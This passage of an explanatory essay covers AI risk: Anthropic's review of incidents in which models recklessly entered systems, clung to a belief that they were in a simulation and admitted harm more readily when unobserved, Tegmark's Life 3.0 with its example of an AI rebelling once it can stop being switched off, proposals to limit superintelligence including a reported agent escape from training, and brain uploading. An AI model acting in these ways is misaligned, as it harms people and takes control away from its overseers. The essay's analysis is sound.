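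"Competence" describes the models less well, because they were skilled enough to get into the systems but misread strong evidence about where they were. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. Clearer hints that it was not did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

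Anthropic also calls the behaviour reckless, a possibility Hawking left out when he contrasted malice with competence. A reckless machine, like a driver who speeds through a town to make a delivery, can do harm through poor judgement as well as through skill. People set the goal and had not specified which systems were off limits, so the case is closer to Russell's incomplete objective than to an AI with a will of its own.

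Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it has already revised its view once. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it had taken the models' stated beliefs at face value. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which makes its apparent openness less reassuring. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

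In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour but have not eliminated it. These models did not try to evade oversight, so the incidents are better evidence of how harm can arise without malice than of whether people could stop a superintelligence.

### Whether people could keep up

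Hawking gave the most detailed support for his last step, that biological evolution is too slow, although he gave none of it to the BBC. In the 1996 lecture he estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by a few million bits over several million years, or about one bit a year. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Publishers were releasing about 50,000 new books in English every year, which at two million bits each contained 100 billion bits. Hawking considered most of this garbage but still thought books added useful information at least millions of times faster than genes did.

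These figures can also be used against his conclusion. If people have adapted through books and institutions for ten thousand years while their genes barely changed, slow genetic change alone does not prevent them from keeping up. They could also adapt by using new tools, including AI.

Hawking would probably answer that people still have to read the books. He calculated that a person reading one book a day would need about 15,000 years to read everything in a national library. Human brains limit how fast people can use what they know, and engineers can increase a machine's computing power far sooner than evolution can improve the human brain.

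Genetic engineering would not close the gap quickly either. A child with edited genes takes about twenty years to grow up, and if developers released a better AI system every year, twenty generations would appear in that time. Hawking also spoke in Cambridge of AI amplifying our minds, which could work much faster. But people who relied on AI to keep up with AI would need systems that stayed under their control.

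## Tegmark's argument that life could escape its biological limits and human control

Like Hawking, his co-author on the 2014 article, Max Tegmark contrasts slow genetic evolution with fast learning, and in *Life 3.0* he uses that contrast to classify life. He defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. A living thing passes on information rather than matter. When a bacterium copies its DNA, for example, it arranges new atoms in the same pattern. Tegmark calls a creature's body its hardware, and its knowledge and skills its software.

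### Three stages of life

Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from Tegmark's book, sorts living things by how much of themselves they can design.

| Stage | Body | Behaviour | Example | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 | Evolves | Evolves | Bacteria | About 4 billion years ago |
| Life 2.0 | Evolves | Largely learned | Humans | About 100,000 years ago |
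| Life 3.0 | Designed | Designed | None yet | Perhaps this century |

Many bacteria change direction when the sugar concentration around them drops. They follow a rule in their DNA that no individual bacterium learns or unlearns. By contrast, a girl who finds out she is allergic to peanuts stops eating them the same day.

Tegmark's main point is that people who learn can add to what they know without waiting for their genes to change. He estimates that a person's DNA stores about a gigabyte and the connections in the brain about 100 terabytes, or 100,000 times as much. He infers that no baby could be born speaking perfect English and ready for a college entrance exam, because the information would not fit in the genes. That inference is doubtful, since a gigabyte holds the text of about a thousand books, but his main point holds without it.

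The boundaries between these stages are fuzzy. Tegmark suggests that mice might be Life 1.1, because they can learn many things but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and that people with artificial knees and pacemakers might be Life 2.1.

The third stage would remove a limit on life, but that alone would not be a break in a curve, prediction, control, the existence of persons or the human line. If people redesigned their own bodies over many centuries, they would become Life 3.0 while their economies, governments and families carried on. A simple robot that could redesign and rebuild itself would also be Life 3.0, even if it had very little intelligence. Tegmark calls Life 3.0 "the master of its own destiny", but the master is whatever does the redesigning. If a machine does it, life could escape its biological limits while people lose control of their own future.

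### How Tegmark defines a singularity

sive.rs' *Life 3.0*, a reader's notes on the book, includes its list of definitions. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish complex goals, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that rapidly leads to superintelligence. Tegmark uses "singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion.

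Like Tegmark, Chalmers defined the singularity as an intelligence explosion, but he did not require it to be rapid. By Tegmark's definitions, superintelligence could arrive slowly, without a singularity, and Life 3.0 could arrive without superintelligence.

His argument that people could lose control has four steps:

1. Intelligence, memory and computation do not depend on the material that carries them out.
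2. Physics permits far more of all three than brains use.
3. Whoever or whatever is most intelligent tends to hold control.
4. So if machines surpass people, the outcome depends on goals that people settle beforehand.

### Computation in any material

The first step in Tegmark's argument is what he calls substrate independence, which he explains with waves. An acoustics engineer can use a sound wave's speed to calculate how it bends through a doorway, without knowing what air is made of.

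Computation works similarly. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. If both inputs come from the same signal, the gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Using a second gate this way to reverse the first gate's output gives a pair that outputs 1 only when both original inputs are 1. With enough NAND gates and memory, engineers can build a machine for any digital computation. The gates can be transistors or, in principle, water valves. Memory needs only a material that stays in the state someone puts it in, such as ink on paper or a magnetised disk.

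A critic can accept all this and still doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from it. It shows what a machine could compute with unlimited time and parts, but not that anyone can find the right program or has the resources to run it. A computer made of water valves might take centuries to do what a phone does in a second, so the material matters a lot in practice.

Tegmark's argument requires only one practical material for intelligence other than brain tissue, and silicon now runs systems that solve major open problems in mathematics. These systems show that advanced reasoning doesn't require neurons, though not that every human ability can run on a chip. Whether a particular person could move to a chip is a separate question, because a machine could match someone's abilities without being that person.

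### The distance to the physical limit

According to Tegmark, the laws of physics allow computers about 10^33 times as powerful as the best of 2017. Reaching that limit would take about 110 doublings, or some 220 years even if computing power doubled every two years.

The size of this gap is weak evidence of how far engineers will get. Light travels about ten million times as fast as a car on a motorway, but that doesn't mean cars are about to become much faster. Ability may also grow far more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad objected, so 110 doublings of computing power need not bring 110 doublings of ability.

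But machines need only a tiny part of that range to surpass people. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains, and its owners can build more. The second step therefore strongly supports the claim that the human level is not a ceiling, but it is a weak basis for predicting how far or how soon machines will pass it.

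### Whether intelligence brings power

Tegmark attributes human dominance to our ability to learn and to share what we learn. Speech let useful knowledge pass from one brain to another, and writing and printing let it outlive the person who had it.

Power depends on weapons, money, allies and legal authority as well as intelligence. The cleverest people rarely govern, and a gunman can control a room full of professors. Even human control over other animals depends more on groups than on individuals, since a lone person without tools would not control a pack of wolves.

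Tegmark describes one way machines could acquire what they lack. If the law let self-driving cars hold their own insurance, it might also let machines own money and property. Machines that invested better than people could then come to own most of the economy. He adds that corporations, which are not human either, already own most of it. This route makes the third step more plausible, but it also shows where people could intervene. For example, if the law barred machines from owning property, a machine would have to find a human partner or break the law.

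Tegmark also draws on game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody would do better by changing only their own strategy. Tegmark argues that a hierarchy is stable only if this also holds between its levels, so that those below have no reason to rebel. Suppose an AI system scores its options by how well they serve its goal. It gives obedience a 10 and rebellion a 4, because its owners would switch it off if it rebelled. If it later finds a way to stop them, rebellion's score might rise to 20. Its owners would then lose control even though its goal had not changed.

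The example assumes that the machine obeys only as a means to its goal. An AI that valued obedience for its own sake would have no reason to rebel, even once it could. So the third step is a tendency whose strength depends on what the machine wants and what people have connected it to. Tegmark writes that a fast rise to superintelligence would make it easier for one system to take over the world, while a slow rise would more likely leave many competitors.

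### Goals settled beforehand

Tegmark calls a superintelligence "friendly" if its goals are aligned with ours. He illustrates the alternative with the same anthill analogy Hawking uses, and describes the movement for beneficial AI as an effort to keep humanity out of the ants' position.

People rarely settle goals in advance, and an AI system's goals need not be right from the start. Developers could correct them over many versions, much as parliaments amend laws that work badly. But if people will at some point lose the ability to change the system, its goals must be right by then, because people will have to live with whatever goals it has.

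An AI with good goals would not necessarily leave people in charge either. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A doctor who shares a patient's goals may still make every decision while the patient is unconscious. Aligned goals might therefore protect people's welfare without keeping them in control, and several of the futures in Tegmark's book have one without the other.

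### The twelve outcomes

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures that Tegmark describes. Its table groups them by whether superintelligence exists, whether humans survive and how much control they have.

| Outcome | What happens | Superintelligence? | Humans survive? | Humans in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
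| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent another | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Yes | Yes | Only of what they own |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier and lets them feel in control | Yes | Yes | Mostly in appearance |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Yes | Yes | No |
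| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals | Yes | Some | No |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | Yes | No | No |
| Descendants | AI replaces people, who see it as their worthy heir | Yes | No | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads share property and have a guaranteed income | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans some AI research | No | Yes | Yes, but only a few |
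| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological life, in the style of the Amish | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means first | No | No | No |

Eight of Tegmark's twelve futures include superintelligence. At least some people survive in six of those eight, so Tegmark does not equate superintelligence with extinction. Some of the futures look unstable. The libertarian utopia, for instance, lasts only while superintelligences respect the property of people who could not stop them from taking it.

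The outcomes also differ in what they break.

| Kind of break | Clear examples | Outcomes that can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured curve | Reversion, as output collapses; gatekeeper, as technical progress stalls | Benevolent dictator, if growth keeps to its trend |
| Prediction | Enslaved god, as people get technology they could not have imagined | Reversion, which may be easier to forecast than life today |
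| Control | Benevolent dictator, zookeeper, conquerors | Enslaved god, egalitarian utopia |
| Existence of persons | Conquerors, self-destruction | Descendants, if everyone lives out a full life |
| Who carries history on | Conquerors, descendants, self-destruction | Benevolent dictator |

Only the conquerors outcome clearly involves all five. Self-destruction comes close, but people might foresee a nuclear war. The egalitarian utopia would change daily life enormously by abolishing property, but it need not involve any of the five unless uploading kills the people who choose it.

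Tegmark gives readers this range because he wants them to ask what should happen. He thinks it is a mistake to ask only what will happen, because people who don't know what they want are unlikely to get it.

### From a pause to a prohibition

Tegmark's proposals for keeping AI under control have become more restrictive. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories carried on. In 2025, Tegmark demanded that companies calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one.

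The institute went further on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so.

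The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Frank Wilczek, another author of the 2014 article. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed more than 134,000 signatures.

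The many signatures from rival camps show that the worry spans parties and professions, but they are weak evidence about public opinion. The institute commissioned a poll on that question. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. The 64% figure is the better guide to support for the Statement.

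The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Tegmark's book sets a higher threshold, intelligence "far beyond" the human level. A system slightly better than the best people at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the Statement's definition but not the book's, so the prohibition could apply well before anyone builds the kind of mind Tegmark described in 2017.

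In October 2026, Tegmark told the science communicator Brian Keating that people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species and not just a tool. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reports his reasoning that a species is something that can retain its complexity and copy itself, and that AI can obviously copy itself. This definition is almost word for word the one he gave for life in 2017. But a program that copies itself onto computers built by people has not designed its own hardware, so it falls short of Life 3.0. To address this, Tegmark describes robots that could clear land, build factories and make more robots.

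He then asked whether people would still be in charge of the Earth and, if not, why they should agree to give that up. Machines with no wish to destroy people might still want to cover California with data centres and treat residents who defended their homes as obstacles. He said that people keep horses, which they like or find useful, but destroy ants that get in their way. Being liked might not protect people much, though. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors took over their work.

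At the end of that month, he told the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that AI was already out of control. According to the headline of L'Italiano's *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo». L'allarme di Tegmark, fisico del MIT* (2026), Elon Musk and Sam Altman are trapped and the world must intervene. Such a trap differs from a machine resisting its owners, because if every company fears losing to the others, all of them may go faster than any of them wants, even while their systems obey them.

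### Proposals to build within limits

Some of the people Tegmark wants to restrain now accept part of his argument. In response to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

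On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also said that an AI agent had broken out of a restricted training environment, and that OpenAI temporarily halted the training and testing of its strongest models in September in response.

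Any limit on AI capability needs a scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale like Celsius, where each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without one, neither "a thousand times smarter" nor a rule that AI may be at most twice as capable as people has a definite meaning.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be 2.3 for the first model and 1.6 for the second. A limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and laboratories would need permission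 to go below it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one good candidate among several. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, when it has learned only to predict text. It leaves out the second stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore obey a limit on perplexity and still make its models more capable.

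Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models published for anyone to run, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall. If the same held at the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index would then still rise by about 7 points a year, instead of 14.

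Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company that had none. But if companies judged their own safeguards, the requirement would depend on their restraint in the race Tegmark calls a trap.

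Kaplan's priority is instead to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He would control how developers reach superintelligence, while OpenAI would limit how capable it becomes. A superintelligence that people built slowly, checking every step, would satisfy Kaplan's condition but could still exceed OpenAI's limit.

Anthropic has also taken some steps on its own. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its computing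 power. Outside evaluators would work inside the company to check this information. Two weeks is short compared with the years a scientific consensus might take, but the proposal includes independent evaluators, which both OpenAI's plan and the Statement lack.

### Whether a prohibition is misguided

Opponents of a ban doubt that anyone could enforce it, and some fear that trying would do harm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called the six-month pause proposed in 2023 a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could impose it, and that it would be bad policy for them to halt technologies they did not understand. That year, OpenAI argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that superintelligence would lead to a much better world, and that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

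Tegmark made nearly the same argument in *Life 3.0*, writing that the only viable way to make the world give up technology broadly was a global totalitarian state. If only some countries gave up a transformative technology, those that kept it would gain enough wealth and power to take over. In 1984, one of his twelve outcomes, he described what such a state might look like.

Tegmark can now reply that a ban on superintelligence is much narrower than giving up technology. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (November 2023), Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with him, proposes hard limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train and run neural networks. Inspectors would have to watch large data centres, which are easier to find than laptops. Aguirre's later essay *Keep the Future Human* would forbid only systems that combine high autonomy, generality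 and intelligence. It would allow narrow systems, general systems that stay at the human level, and capable programs that only answer questions.

However, a fixed computing limit would weaken over time. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a developer could legally train a system that would originally have required about a thousand times the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller computers, which brings back the worry about surveillance.

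Critics also argue that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of smarter AI. OpenAI's leaders call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", because AI speeds up science, helps to find treatments and strengthens cyber defence. Hardin, speaking for the institute, replies that controllable tools could bring such benefits without superintelligence. Nobody knows how far that is true, because nobody can yet identify the cures that only a superintelligence could find.

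Russell, who signed the Statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That brings it closer to OpenAI's plan, under which developers also have to show that their safeguards work before they go further. But under the Statement, scientists and the public decide, and if they never agreed, the prohibition would be permanent.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, offers a possible compromise in an essay on interest.co.nz. He proposes a "Humanist Superintelligence" that would stay subordinate to people and surpass them only in particular domains. A machine that excelled at medical diagnosis and could do nothing else would not be a superintelligence by Tegmark's definition, despite Suleyman's term, and it would be legal under Aguirre's rules.

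## Whether a person would survive being uploaded

Uploads live alongside humans in two of the twelve futures in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, the libertarian and egalitarian utopias. Anyone who wanted to become an upload would need to know whether they would wake up as the upload or die and leave a copy behind.

In 2013, at a Cambridge screening of a film about his life, Hawking said it was "theoretically possible to copy the brain onto a computer", as Vice's *Scientists Are Convinced Mind Transfer Is the Key to Immortality* reports. He described the result as a form of life after death. According to a Guardian article archived in News Sniffer's *Stephen Hawking*, he also said this was "way beyond our present capabilities" and dismissed the conventional afterlife as a fairy tale.

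Tegmark's claim that intelligence does not depend on the material it runs on also supports the possibility of uploading. But neither he nor Hawking settled whether the original person would survive. A perfect copy of Hawking's brain might have been able to give his lectures, but that would not show that Hawking had survived.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To make an upload, engineers would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. Researchers already do a version of this with small animals. They preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

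The modellers then give each neuron an equation. In a common simple version, the neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and each signal adds 4. Three signals in quick succession make the neuron fire, but if they arrive slowly, the total drains away between them and the neuron doesn't fire. Finally, the modellers connect the simulated brain to a real or virtual body, which supplies sensory input and carries out the brain's movements.

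*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. An upload has to be an emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory in the copied brain, or report that it had none.

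*Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity, describes three main ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record it layer by layer and load the result into a computer, and the original does not survive. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons, learn how each one behaves and replace them one by one until no biological neurons are left. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the living brain in enough detail to copy it without harming it. Chalmers saw no technology on the horizon that could do this.

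### How far brain emulation has got

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of only a few small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it, in about ten worms | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 (male brain and nerve cord) | All of it, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
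| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre, with 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked | Tiny samples in hospital patients |

The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain. In September 2026, researchers published the largest complete map so far, of the male fly's central nervous system. It contains 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026) and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, so mapping one at the same rate would take some 23 million years of work.

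Better software should reduce that figure greatly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Even at $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. The images would also fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives before compression.

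Recording a living brain is harder than scanning a dead one, and may be a deeper problem than money or time. A dead brain does not change during scanning, so researchers can take as long as they need. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any living animal's neurons at once, let alone every time each neuron fires. Researchers could therefore end up with a complete map of a human brain and little idea of how its parts behave.

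Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their strength or how long a signal takes to cross them. In one well-known model of the fly brain, every neuron follows the same rule with the same settings, and a single number, found by trial and error, converts the count of connections into strength. This method was enough to reproduce some simple behaviour, but it would be a poor way to copy a person, because memories are thought to depend largely on the strengths of individual connections.

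In March 2026, the company Eon Systems used that model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to control a virtual fly. In a video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objected that the virtual body's own software produced the walking and that the brain model only switched such routines on. It also said that an upload would have to carry the memories of an individual fly, while Eon's model was generic.

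Eon Systems concedes much of this in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team chose by hand how brain signals would affect the body, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. The simulation largely leaves out hormones and learning, so a person copied this way could not form lasting new memories.

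An experiment published in August shows how misleading lifelike movement can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They randomly matched signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained a separate network to turn the worm's output into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs. A randomly wired brain would have done just as well, because all the learning took place in the added network. Eon's fly is better grounded in biology, since the neurons that steer it also help to steer real flies, but its walk is not evidence that anyone has copied a fly's mind.

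The Stanford Digital Brain Project scans the brains of human volunteers as they watch and describe scenes, and uses the data to build a predictive model, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). The scanners can't pick out single neurons. The model may become useful to doctors, but however well it predicted a volunteer's brain activity, it would be a simulation of that person and not an upload.

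### Whether the upload would be conscious

The philosopher Susan Schneider rejects uploading as a route to immortality and calls it suicide. "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you", she says in Nautilus' *Would you have any cosmetic neurology done*. These claims are separate, because an upload might have experiences and still be a new person.

Chalmers thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce exactly how each neuron responds to its inputs, which Penrose would deny. He imagines surgeons replacing a conscious person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond in the same way. Every remaining neuron receives the signals it would have received anyway, so the person behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. By the end, the whole brain is artificial, and Chalmers considers what might have happened to the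 person's consciousness along the way.

Consciousness might have vanished all at once, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron. That seems very unlikely, and if they replaced that neuron in smaller pieces, replacing one tiny piece would have to end consciousness. Consciousness might instead have faded, so that halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while describing a red sunset and sincerely believing that they saw red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, healthy person could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would most probably remain throughout, and so be present in the finished upload.

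People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. But their mistake shows when they walk into furniture, and their brain damage helps explain it. The half-replaced person would make no such errors, so the parallel is only partial.

Searle, whose Chinese room argument holds that running a program is not enough for understanding, accepted that experience could fade. He imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as silicon chips replace the brain, while the patient's mouth keeps calmly describing things the patient no longer sees. In Searle's view, brains cause consciousness through their biology. Just as a computer model of a storm does not make anyone wet, a computer model of that biology need not cause consciousness.

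Chalmers agrees about the storm but replies that some things do survive simulation. A simulated computer, for example, really does compute. He thinks consciousness also survives simulation, because it depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. He bases this view on the replacement argument. Neither side can test its position, since nobody can measure consciousness, and Chalmers admits that no one knows how neurons produce it either.

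The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a more specific objection. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another in ways they could not if the system were divided. In a brain, billions of neurons affect each other at the same time. An ordinary computer simulating them reuses the same small circuits to calculate one neuron's state after another. Those circuits are not connected the way the brain's neurons are, so the theory implies that the computer would have almost no consciousness, however accurate the simulation.

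The design of the replacements therefore matters. Chalmers allows for two designs: the new parts either sit where the neurons were or send their signals by radio to a computer that does all the processing. If a chip with the same connections replaced each neuron in the same place, the physical structure would stay much the same, and a supporter of the theory could accept that the person stayed conscious. If a central computer took over, the supporter would have to say that consciousness faded away without the person noticing. Chalmers's argument shows that this is a strange belief, but does not prove it false.

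He also predicts that most people would stop doubting once their friends and relatives had artificial brain parts and behaved normally. He is probably right, but a friend whose consciousness had faded would by definition behave the same way, so people could not tell from normal behaviour whether their belief was true.

### Who the upload would be

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers compares it with a molecule-for-molecule twin, who has the same kinds of thoughts and feelings as you. If someone kills you, the twin's survival does not keep you alive, so having the same organisation as a person is not enough to be that person.

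Philosophers disagree about what else survival requires. On biological views, a person lasts as long as a particular brain or living body does. On psychological views, a person lasts as long as their mental states are continuous in the right way, such as through memories caused by earlier experiences. The philosopher Eric Olson explains how supporters of uploading use this idea. They argue that your mental life today resembles yesterday's because yesterday's caused it, and that the upload's would resemble yours for the same reason. If such continuity makes you the same person from day to day, the upload would be you. On closest-continuer views, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough.

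These views give different answers about who Dave is after an upload.

| What happens | Biological view | Psychological view | Closest-continuer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original survives beside the upload | The original is Dave | Both are continuous with Dave | The original is Dave |
| The scan destroys the original | Dave is dead | The upload is Dave | The upload is Dave, if close enough |
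| Devices replace his neurons over a year | Dave dies at some stage | The upload is Dave | The upload is Dave |

When the original survives, Chalmers calls him BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave still owns Dave's house and is still married to Dave's wife, because BioDave is Dave. This is easy to explain on the biological view but harder on the psychological view, because DigiDave remembers the wedding just as well. They can't both be Dave, because then they would be the same person as each other, yet BioDave might be asleep while DigiDave is reading.

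This case gives Chalmers an argument against destructive uploading. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn DigiDave into Dave. A closest-continuer theorist answers that the killing removes a better candidate for being Dave. But suppose the clinic starts the upload in one city and is due to destroy the brain in another, where a power cut delays the staff. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on a power cut hundreds of miles away that had no effect on DigiDave. Many philosophers find that hard to accept.

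### Replacing a brain over a year

Gradual replacement is the most favourable case for uploading. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. To finish within a year, they would have to replace 1% every three or four days, or about 2,700 neurons a second. Dave seems to survive the first replacement and each one after it. If he is the same person after each step as before it, he is the same person at the end.

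Someone who denies that the patient survives has to say which step killed him. If it was the 40th, the surgeons could divide that step into smaller ones, down to a single neuron. People lose neurons all the time, and nobody thinks losing one is fatal.

But arguments of this form can mislead. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves none. A critic can say that Dave's survival likewise comes in degrees and that the process slowly kills him. Chalmers replies that the body also replaces the matter in our brains over the years, and we don't conclude that this is slowly killing us. That reply is weaker against a biological view, because Dave ends up without the living brain that ordinary replacement preserves.

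Chalmers has another argument that does not depend on counting steps. If Dave stays awake throughout and his experience has no gaps, there is a single stream of consciousness, and it seems natural to say that one person had it. People survive general anaesthetics, so an unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival, but it might still be sufficient. The argument works only if the artificial parts are conscious, which Searle would deny.

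Chalmers then considers faster replacements. If Dave survives one that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. An instant replacement is only slightly faster, and it amounts to destructive uploading, so perhaps people could survive that too.

The philosopher Joseph Corabi and Schneider use the same similarity to reach the opposite conclusion. They see good reason to think that instant destructive uploading would not preserve a person, and argue that gradual uploading raises exactly the same problems. Schneider has pointed out elsewhere that people, like other physical objects, travel through space along continuous paths. A person who moved from a skull to a distant computer without crossing the space between would be a very odd kind of object. If fast and slow uploading are alike, that alone does not show whether a person would survive both or neither.

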